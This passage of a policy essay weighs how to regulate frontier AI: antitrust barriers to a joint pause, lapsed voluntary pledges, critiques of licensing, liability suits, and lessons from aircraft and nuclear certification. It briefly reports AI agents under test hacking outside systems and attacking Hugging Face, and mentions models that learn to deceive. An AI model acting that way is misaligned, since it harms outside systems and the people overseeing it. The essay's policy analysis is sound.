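The court would need to find an agreement. A company that decides on its own to pause has made no agreement, even if the public pressed it to pause, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's delays raise little concern. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal "per se", which means the court will not consider any justification. Agreements to restrict output are a standard example, and a promise among competitors not to develop or release products looks very much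 like one.

The companies could try to escape the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason even though colleges had agreed to limit television broadcasts of their football games, because college sport cannot exist without some agreement among the teams. The NCAA still lost the case. AI companies would find this argument harder to make, since they can build models without agreeing with one another.

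The rule of reason might not protect them either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the defense as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public. AI companies would similarly argue that competition in their industry is too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to them, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who weren't customers of any AI company. But a company would still risk years of litigation, triple damages and class actions. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

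The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. If each company can decide for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but rivals get little assurance that it will. A formal pact carries the most legal risk. Felstead considers it more defensible for each company to sign a separate contract with a shared auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Even then, one company's failed test would hold back another company's products. Firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause trustworthy, but they are also good evidence of an unlawful agreement.

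Much other cooperation is already lawful. Companies can publish safety research, copy each other's practices and set limits for themselves. They can also lobby together for a law that would slow them all down, because the Supreme Court has held since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that antitrust law does not forbid joint petitions to government. The meetings promised in the White House Accord are probably safe if the companies discuss testing methods, but less so if they discuss release dates. Trump's signature would not protect the companies. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies were not immune just because government officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it.

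### Exemptions and government supervision

The Justice Department and the FTC are jointly reviewing their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several commenters have asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. New guidance could describe the kinds of pause that should be judged under the rule of reason. It would reassure companies about federal enforcement but would not bind private plaintiffs or the states.

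Congress could pass an antitrust exemption that would make a pact between companies legal, though it would not make any company join or keep to it. Congress could also provide for government supervision, as the Defense Production Act does. Under that law, companies that carry out a voluntary agreement approved and overseen by the federal government have a defense against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. A pause would be an odd use of a law meant mainly to get things made, but Congress could copy the arrangement, with officials approving the terms and attending the meetings.

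Felstead calls a statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds the "cleanest solution", though he also thinks it is the least likely in the near term. Companies obeying such a law would not be conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear.

Requests for an antitrust exemption can look self-serving. A joint slowdown would let the leading companies spend less on racing one another while keeping their positions, and their talks could turn into ordinary collusion over products and prices. Felstead, who wants a narrow legal route for safety cooperation, opposes any general exemption for this reason. The timing adds to the suspicion. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. Dave Karpf had already complained that Amodei's fears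 did not stop the company from going public. This doesn't show that the fears are insincere, but it does suggest that somebody other than the beneficiaries should write the terms of an exemption.

### Whether voluntary commitments last

Companies have weakened their promises when keeping them became a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and by June it was offering to pause only if its rivals verifiably did the same. The organizers of a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the February decision, and the Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures on the statement within a week. OpenAI had similarly revised its Preparedness Framework in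 April 2025 to say that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Both changes make one company's caution depend on its rivals' caution, as expected if slowing down alone is the worst outcome for a company. They don't prove bad faith, because a company may still show restraint that it no longer promises. Anthropic delayed its training run nine months after it gave up the pledge. But rivals can't plan around restraint that a company could abandon at any time.

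Companies may also fail to act on what they know, which weakens the argument that they are best placed to respond. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's internal team and board committee might have made such warnings harder to ignore, but the executives would still have been free to proceed.

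The signatories left open whether their promises should replace regulation or prepare for it. They wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Amodei likewise presents Anthropic's own measures as first steps toward following the legislation he proposes. Politicians who dislike regulation may treat the promises as a reason not to legislate, as Sacks's reaction suggests. But voluntary work also produces things that a future regulator would need, including comparable measurements and outside evaluators with experience inside the companies. And because six companies have now agreed in writing to independent audits, they could not easily tell Congress that such audits are unworkable.

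## The case against regulating AI development

The leading AI companies now say publicly that development needs limits, so the most forceful opposition to binding rules comes from outside them. David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026, now chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down if they wished, but should stop asking for an approval process and for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies.

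Opponents of regulation disagree about how dangerous AI is. Sacks thinks the fear of AI is "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. If he is right, delaying development would do harm and bring almost no benefit, however the regulation was designed. Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, grants in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that the challenge is grave and urgent, but objects that controls on development will not work.

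Winter and Bullock argue that support for a hands-off policy usually depends on an unstated doubt that AI will become very powerful. Hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons freely, so people who expect AI to have comparable military importance need another reason to leave it unregulated. Their remaining objections are about whether rules would reduce the danger and what drawbacks the rules would have. Some of these objections apply to any regulation, but more apply only to badly designed regulation.

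### Setting standards for a moving technology

Officials find it hard to write rules for a technology that is still developing. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately.

California nearly had the same experience with AI. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required safety plans from developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that gets better answers by reasoning for longer before it replies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. In January 2025 the Chinese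 company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, recommends waiting for better information before regulating AI, because the costs of regulation are hard to reverse. It calls the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value". It also thinks the US approval process for medical devices is a poor fit for AI, because it assumes that a product stays the same after approval.

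But a catastrophe is harder to reverse than a statute, so the wish to keep options open can also favor acting early. SB 1047's main weakness was a fixed number that only a new bill could change. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models the rules cover and update the definition as the technology changes. Officials can also ask a developer for evidence that its model is safe without knowing how to build a safe model themselves, but they need experts to judge that evidence, and recruiting those experts takes years. The objection is therefore a good reason not to write detailed technical rules today, but a poor reason to delay preparing to regulate.

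### Queues and delayed benefits

In August 2026 Sacks said that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait in line for driving licenses. He predicted long queues of models awaiting approval and a handicap for the United States against China, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*

The length of the queue would depend on what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier. If ten companies each submitted four models a year and a review took two months, the agency would have about seven reviews under way at any time, which it could probably staff. But developers adjust their models constantly, and if every adjustment counted as a new model, the queue could grow very quickly.

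How much a mandatory review slows progress depends on whether the developer can work on the next generation of models during the review. Suppose a developer produces a new generation every four months. If a two-month review delays only the release, the public gets each model two months late, but the lag does not grow. If the developer cannot start the next generation until the last one passes review, each takes six months, and after two years the developer has completed four generations instead of six. Supporters of restraint want that slowdown, so they can't dismiss Sacks's complaint as a misunderstanding.

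Carlsmith puts a person's background risk of death at about 0.75% a year. At that rate, a single two-month delay would lower each person's chance of survival by at most about 0.125 percentage points. A review that caused this delay would be worth it only if it cut the risk of a catastrophe killing everyone by more than that.

Koonin doubts that any administration could sustain limits on AI indefinitely. He argues that few people lose anything when a country gives up nuclear weapons, but limits on AI would deprive patients, farmers and teachers of better tools. This is a serious problem for restraints lasting decades. A shorter limit on frontier development would be easier to sustain, because hospitals could keep the systems they already have and developers could go on improving specialized ones.

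Kahn replies to Sacks that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars. That is true, but people have also seen many car crashes. Voters may be less patient with an AI regulator whose main achievement is preventing harms they have never seen.

### Compliance costs and capture

Complying with a safety rule can cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in August, so it would pay about 0.03% of its revenue. A startup with $100 million in annual revenue would pay 20%.

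Sacks accuses Anthropic of exploiting this by frightening the government into rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. This would be regulatory capture, in which regulated firms bend a regulator's decisions towards their own interests. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports that he also warns of a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI". FINRA is the US brokerage industry's own supervisory body. Sacks expects an AI equivalent to begin with voluntary standards and end with mandatory ones that disadvantage open models.

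Anthropic's answer is to exempt smaller companies. Amodei says it tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers while helping their smaller competitors, often with exemptions based on revenue or training spending. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has also defended simple rules with thresholds that protect startups, according to The Decoder.

Size thresholds largely address the complaint about costs. If a law covered only companies spending at least $1 billion a year on AI research, a requirement costing $20 million would add at most 2% to that spending. Thresholds are less effective against regulatory capture. A successful startup would cross the threshold just as it began to threaten the leaders, and would then face a regulator whose procedures had developed around those leaders. A regulator that oversees only a few companies also depends on them for information and may lose its best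 staff to them. Critics of aircraft certification make a similar complaint about Boeing.

Thresholds would not protect open-weight models released by a large company such as Meta either. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would effectively ban them. Amodei says he wants to leave room for open weights, but a regulator would have to decide how much.

Some critics who fear capture still want regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no rules are needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them. Kahn notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety laws. Restaurants are much cheaper to start than frontier AI companies, so this comparison understates how much regulation could limit competition in AI. But the cost of computing power had already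 limited the frontier to a few companies before any approval law existed, so such a law is more likely to protect the current leaders from new challengers than to destroy a crowded market.

### Giving governments power over models

Sacks says that Amodei believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's side believes it is "too powerful to centralize". Officials who can withhold approval have power over a company even if they never reject an application. They can keep asking for more tests until the company drops a lawsuit or changes how its chatbot answers political questions. Such pressure could influence what millions of people read, and the public might never learn of it.

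The Trump administration showed how a government might use such power when it temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that AI executives who had backed deregulation complained that the administration's improvised crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed. The episode supports the fear of state misuse, but it also weakens the case against a statute, because the government acted without a licensing law. A statute could limit the grounds for blocking a model, require written reasons and give the company a quick appeal. An independent certifier would also make it harder for politicians to interfere, although the government would keep some influence if it licensed the certifiers.

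The law could treat a model as approved once the certifier misses a deadline. This would prevent officials from punishing a company by stalling, but it could also let the company proceed with a model that nobody has found safe, which conflicts with the law's purpose. A better arrangement might let a court order the certifier to decide by a certain date without telling it what to decide. US courts can already do this when a federal agency delays unreasonably.

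The claim that AI is too powerful to centralize is hard to reconcile with the claim that fear of it is a panic. Sacks could reply that AI is dangerous mainly in the hands of governments. But leaving the leading companies unregulated doesn't distribute their models' power to anyone else.

### Koonin's verification argument

Koonin accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders. He thinks developing more capable systems is different because outsiders can hardly detect it. Nuclear weapons are the easiest to police because they need enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials that inspectors can visit and count. Biological weapons are harder to police because a laboratory may be enough to make them, but DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences, large trials are difficult to hide, and a government might vaccinate its own people before an attack.

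In his view, AI development offers no comparable signs. The chips are on general sale and the main methods are public. A finished model is a file that people can copy in seconds. From outside, a training run on rented computers looks like other large computing jobs, such as weather forecasting.

Koonin mainly argues against the idea of controlling AI worldwide, and he says the difficulty of detecting training runs does not make domestic oversight pointless. The companies that a national law would cover operate openly. Their most advanced systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, whereas Koonin's example of an undetectable run is a fairly small model with 70 billion parameters. An inspector inside a company can also read the code and question the staff instead of guessing from outside what the computers are doing. A dishonest company might still hide a forbidden experiment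 among thousands of permitted ones, especially in research on algorithms.

Koonin also doubts that supervisors would have enough leverage. A bank obeys its supervisors because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. He thinks an AI company that disliked its supervisors could relocate, spread out its work or publish its models. Moving would be slow for a company that depends on American data centers and customers. A government could also make AI companies dependent on it, as banks are, by requiring a license to buy large amounts of computing power. Publication is a more serious threat because nobody can undo it, so a law would have to require approval before a company releases a model's weights.

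Koonin would require developers to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to let a government body inspect them. He prefers this to approval before release, which "implies the ability to stop something". Within one country, the difficulty of verification is a weak reason for that preference, because officials who can tell whether a company's records are true can also check much of the evidence in a safety case. Koonin's better reason is that requiring approval could hold back American companies while others continue.

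### Regulating uses instead

Some opponents would regulate how people use AI instead of how it is developed. They argue that officials know more about lending or medicine than about neural networks, and that this approach leaves researchers free to experiment.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on the use of AI can be more burdensome than rules for developers. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses whose AI systems affected decisions about jobs, loans and other important services. It defined these decisions so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

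Rules for users would also miss some of the worst dangers. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can seldom detect or correct this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no outside users, because OpenAI was testing them.

### Leaving harm to the courts

Liability can make companies careful without anyone writing a technical standard. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will take any precaution that costs less than the damages it expects to avoid, and it usually knows its own systems best. Europe is extending this approach by treating standalone software as a product under strict liability from December 9, 2026, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

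Askell and colleagues noted that a company can lose only what it owns. This can greatly weaken its incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a company worth $50 billion can spend $2 billion on containment that cuts the chance of an accident from 3% to 1%, and the accident would do $200 billion of damage. The precaution prevents 0.02 × $200 billion = $4 billion of expected harm, so society gains if the company takes it. But the company can lose at most $50 billion, so the precaution is worth only 0.02 × $50 billion = $1 billion to its owners, and they will not pay $2 billion for it. If the accident did $10 trillion of damage, the precaution would prevent $200 billion of expected harm, but the owners would still value it at $1 billion.

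Economists call such a company judgment-proof. The largest AI companies are much richer than the one in the example. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so on paper it could cover the $200 billion accident, though not an engineered pandemic. Compulsory insurance would help with accidents that insurers can cover. Courts could also award extra damages for small accidents that might easily have been huge, while the company can still pay.

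Dean Ball worries that liability would reach too far. In *Where We Are Headed Part II*, he imagines someone who finds a spring whose water gives people human intelligence, and asks whether the finder should be liable for everything those people later do with it. The usual reply is that negligence law requires only reasonable care. Ball accepts that courts might settle on such a standard but doubts that lawsuits work so neatly in practice. His objection is persuasive when a developer's customers commit crimes, but less so when the developer's own agents do the damage.

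Sacks also objects that an approval process would replace product liability, but a law can require approval and still let injured people sue.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. At least eight states were already suing the company over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users. Florida's suit, for example, includes claims of negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). California's case is mainly about what OpenAI did with experimental models inside the company.

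The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face hack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also claims that OpenAI is a public nuisance and misled people about its safety. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the state wants a judge to make the company change its practices, pay penalties and give up profits from the risky practices. OpenAI answers that the state is singling it out for a challenge every major lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

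The case will test whether general laws on nuisance and unfair business practices apply to a company's internal experiments. The court may also have to decide which safeguards were necessary without a detailed legal standard for testing AI. OpenAI's answer could help it argue that it took as much care as its rivals, but a problem known throughout the industry is harder to call unforeseeable.

The penalties may be too small to deter anyone. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation. If a California court could impose a fine that large for each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, the total would be about $7 million. An order to change practices or surrender profits would have a much greater effect.

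Even if California wins completely, the order will bind only OpenAI. A separate suit comes closer to a common limit. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups seek an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. If they succeed, a judge will in effect be regulating the main American developers, probably with less technical help than an agency would have, which may not be what people who want courts instead of regulators have in mind.

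### Regulating large developers as entities

Ball and Ramakrishnan, who disagree on some details of AI policy, propose a middle course of applying the law to large developers as companies instead of to particular models or uses. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

Officials can track spending more easily than the computing power used in training. A law based on computing power would have to specify, for instance, whether failed training runs count. A law that applied only to models with dangerous tendencies would be worse, because developers would have a reason not to look for those tendencies.

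US law already regulates banks and insurers largely as whole companies, while it approves drugs one by one. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that a drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI developer is more like a bank, because it keeps changing its models and one security failure can affect all of them. Rules for the whole company could also cover theft of research secrets, sabotage by employees and the company's internal use of its models.

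These duties might include only regular disclosure, or a law might also require a chief risk officer and independent auditors for risky decisions. At the strictest, officials could inspect AI companies as constantly as they inspect nuclear plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose among these options. Their proposal deals well with outdated thresholds and burdens on startups, but it leaves open whether developers should need approval. It is compatible with Carlsmith's certificates, since a law could require one whenever a covered company made a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whether or not the company called the result a new model.

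Companies might try to escape the law by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and this trick would be easy to spot in such a small industry. Cheap but dangerous models are a harder problem. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, a law for billion-dollar companies would miss many of their developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on possessing or using such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier models.

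## What flight and nuclear power show about approval before operation

Carlsmith wants the law to demand at least as much proof of safety from AI companies as it does for commercial flight or nuclear power, and Amodei bases his proposal on the FAA. Aviation and nuclear power both require approval before operation, and companies comply. No American airline sells tickets on uncertified airliners, and no utility runs an unlicensed power reactor. An approval law can evidently leave companies competing, but it can also coincide with a near halt in construction. Flying became far safer while traffic grew, and Boeing and Airbus kept competing throughout, whereas American utilities almost stopped building reactors.

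### How the FAA certifies an airliner

A manufacturer with a new design applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which approves the design. The company and the agency first agree on the certification basis, the list of rules the aircraft has to meet. These are normally the rules in force on the day of the application, so the requirements don't change during development. The FAA writes special conditions for any novel feature that the rules do not cover. A company that modifies an approved aircraft can often keep older rules where newer ones would be impractical, which makes the modified version much cheaper to certify than a new design.

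The company then plans how to show that it meets each rule. For the aircraft's systems, the main evidence is a failure analysis, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes an accepted way of doing one. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, ask what would happen if each one failed or acted at the wrong moment, and classify the effects by severity. Failures with more severe effects must be less likely.

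| Severity of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

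The one-in-a-billion figure comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Officials put the chance of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of these accidents. They reasoned that all of Concorde's catastrophic system failures together should therefore happen less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that there were no more than a hundred catastrophic ones and gave each an equal share:

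10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The number depends on some rough guesses. The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, but it warns that meeting the number is not enough if experience shows the failure can happen.

No test could confirm such a small probability directly. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to fly about three billion hours without seeing it, which would take one aircraft more than 340,000 years. A test program of 3,000 hours without the failure shows only that the rate is probably below one per thousand hours. The rest of the evidence has to come from knowing how the aircraft works. Engineers draw a fault tree, which starts from a disaster and works down to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. They then multiply the known failure rates of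 the parts in each combination.

This multiplication is valid only if the parts fail independently. Suppose an aircraft has two units that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and it crashes only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, it crashes once in 10 billion hours, well within the limit. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both units, such as a fire or a shared design error, it crashes about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times too often. So engineers have to look for shared causes of failure. The rules also forbid designs in which a single failure leads to catastrophe, with narrow exceptions.

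Nobody can test every state that complex software might be in, so the FAA accepts a different approach, which it calls development assurance. The company writes down what the software must do, checks that these requirements are complete and correct, and verifies that the finished system meets them, with more rigor where a malfunction would do more harm. This provides evidence of how carefully the software was built, but not a measured failure rate.

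Physical tests check much of the rest. The wings have to hold one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service, and a full cabin has to empty within 90 seconds through half the exits. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft themselves. But the agency has far too few engineers to examine every part of a design, so it delegates many of the checks. Boeing employees called authorized representatives decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of Boeing's designs comply with the rules.

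The FAA's authority continues after it issues the certificate. It can order repairs to aircraft already in service, and it can ground them.

### How much certification contributed to safer flying

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimate that a passenger's risk of death per boarding fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. In the United States, no passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington.

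Certification explains only part of this improvement. The United States has had type certificates since the 1920s, so they were already in place when flying was much more dangerous. If the British officials were right that aircraft systems caused a tenth of severe accidents, perfect systems would have cut the total by only a tenth, but the actual fall was about 97%. Type certification also covers engines and structures, so its share may be much larger. But pilots also got better training and realistic simulators, new instruments warned them of nearby mountains and other aircraft, and investigators found the causes of crashes and published them. Regulators made many of these improvements compulsory. Their effects are hard to separate from those of certification because no large country lets uncertified airliners carry passengers, which leaves nothing to compare against.

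An AI law that copied only the certification requirement would probably not reproduce this safety record, because much of the improvement came from decades of learning from accidents, each of which killed at most a few hundred people.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with more efficient engines. Boeing answered with the 737 MAX, which put larger engines on an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 the company cut 2,000 hours from its avionics testing to save money. Democratic staff wrote the report but drew heavily on Boeing's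 emails and records.

Boeing told airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each aircraft it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required that training. Southwest had ordered 200 and had an option on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

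The larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might have a "greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative, whose job was to represent the FAA, also agreed.

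The rule against single failures should have prevented a design with one sensor, but it applied only if Boeing classified the failure as catastrophic. Boeing did not, because it assumed that pilots would quickly counter an unwanted activation. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". At least four authorized representatives knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

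In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speeds and did not repeat its failure analysis. Hours after managers approved the change, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the change. The FAA certified the aircraft a year later.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the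 European Union and Canada had done so, and kept it grounded until November 2020.

Boeing shared the fault with others. Investigators rejected photographs that a Lion Air mechanic had offered as proof of a repair. On the same aircraft's previous flight, a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit had worked out how to stop the problem, but the captain didn't record the remedy for the next crew. Boeing's design was still bad, because the crew on that earlier flight needed an extra pilot's help to deal with the problem.

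Certification stopped Boeing from selling an unapproved aircraft, but Boeing could still compete by getting approval sooner and with less review. An AI developer under an approval law would have the same reason to call a new model an update. Boeing and the FAA both suggested afterwards that the certification had followed the rules, which would mean that a certifier can do what the law requires and still approve something dangerous.

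The delegated reviewers are an obvious weakness. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the reviewers who responded said they perceived undue pressure. But using government staff instead would not have fully solved the problem, because FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing.

The crisis cost Boeing about $20 billion. Boeing stood to save at most $400 million on the Southwest contract, so the risk made financial sense only if it put the chance of such a disaster below 2%. It presumably thought the chance was far lower. A penalty that follows an accident does little to restrain a company that doesn't expect one. A penalty for operating without approval avoids this problem, provided the company has to disclose what it knows.

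Congress tried to ensure this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the controls without a command from the pilot. It gives the FAA a say in which manufacturer employees may act on the agency's behalf, and forbids managers from interfering with those employees. It also requires the FAA to get clearer documentation of failures and of how quickly pilots respond. The FAA published its guidance on this in August 2024, replacing a version from 1988. That same month it issued *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that standardized the criteria for judging systems.

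Pressure on the regulator continued. The act set a deadline after which new airliners would need a modern crew-alerting system, which the 737 lacks. When Boeing was about to miss the deadline with two more versions of the MAX, Congress waived it in return for other safety improvements. But the FAA also became tougher, and after a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight in January 2024, it limited Boeing to making 38 of the aircraft a month until October 2025. So a regulator can slow down one of two fierce competitors when it has good reason, although this limit covered production rather than development and left Airbus free to continue.

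### How American regulators license reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses American reactors. Under the older procedure, a utility first obtains a construction permit, based on a preliminary safety analysis and a study of the site. It applies for an operating license once it has a final design. Because construction can start before the operating license is granted, a company can end up with an expensive plant that it cannot use. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially, largely because state and local officials refused to take part in evacuation planning.

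In 1989 the NRC created a combined license for building and operating a reactor. The company settles the design before construction, then must pass agreed inspections and tests before loading fuel. After that, operators raise the power in steps and check the reactor at each one. NRC inspectors work full time at every plant.

Analysts estimate the danger mainly through probabilistic risk assessment. They list events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or the loss of power from the grid, and trace what happens as each safety system works or fails. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 30 years, its backup generators all fail in one of every 1,000 such outages, and in one of every ten of those cases the staff cannot restore power before the fuel overheats. That sequence damages the reactor core about once in 300,000 years. Analysts calculate the frequencies of thousands of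 such sequences and add them to get the core damage frequency.

In 1986 the NRC set the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face, and it set a similar goal for cancer. As a more practical benchmark, it uses a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, a fleet of about 95 reactors would have roughly one core damage accident a century. Newer designs have much lower estimated frequencies.

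Past accidents suggest some caution about such estimates. Those at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged the cores of five reactors, in about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is one reactor per 4,000 reactor-years, although the count includes a Soviet design that the NRC would never have licensed. The American record, one accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, is compatible with the benchmark but far too short to confirm it.

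At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled most of the backup generators at once. An analyst can multiply probabilities correctly and still leave out an event like this. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara which found that Japanese nuclear governance had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while the formal procedures continued.

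### The British safety case

Britain sets goals and makes the operator argue that it has met them, whereas American rules often tell the operator in detail what to do. A company needs a site license from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and the license's standard conditions require it to keep a safety case covering the plant's whole life. The company must show that it has reduced risks as low as reasonably practicable, which means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The ONR can also require the company to get its consent before important steps such as starting up a new reactor.

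The regulator also publishes numerical targets for its inspectors. Across a whole site, the yearly chance of accidents that would eventually kill 100 or more people should be below one in 100,000, and ideally below one in 10 million. Operators usually have to keep reducing a risk that falls between these figures if they reasonably can.

In 2018 the energy company EDF inspected a reactor at Hunterston B in Scotland and found more cracks in its graphite core than its safety case allowed. The reactor stayed shut until August 2020, when the ONR accepted a new safety case and allowed it to run for only about six months. It had stayed shut because EDF had not yet shown that it was safe, even though nobody had proved that it was dangerous. Carlsmith wants the same burden of proof for AI.

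The British approach seems better suited to AI than a detailed rulebook, because officials do not have to know in advance how a developer will make its system safe. But it relies more on their judgment, and the ONR's officials could draw on decades of research into how graphite ages.

### The price of nuclear licensing

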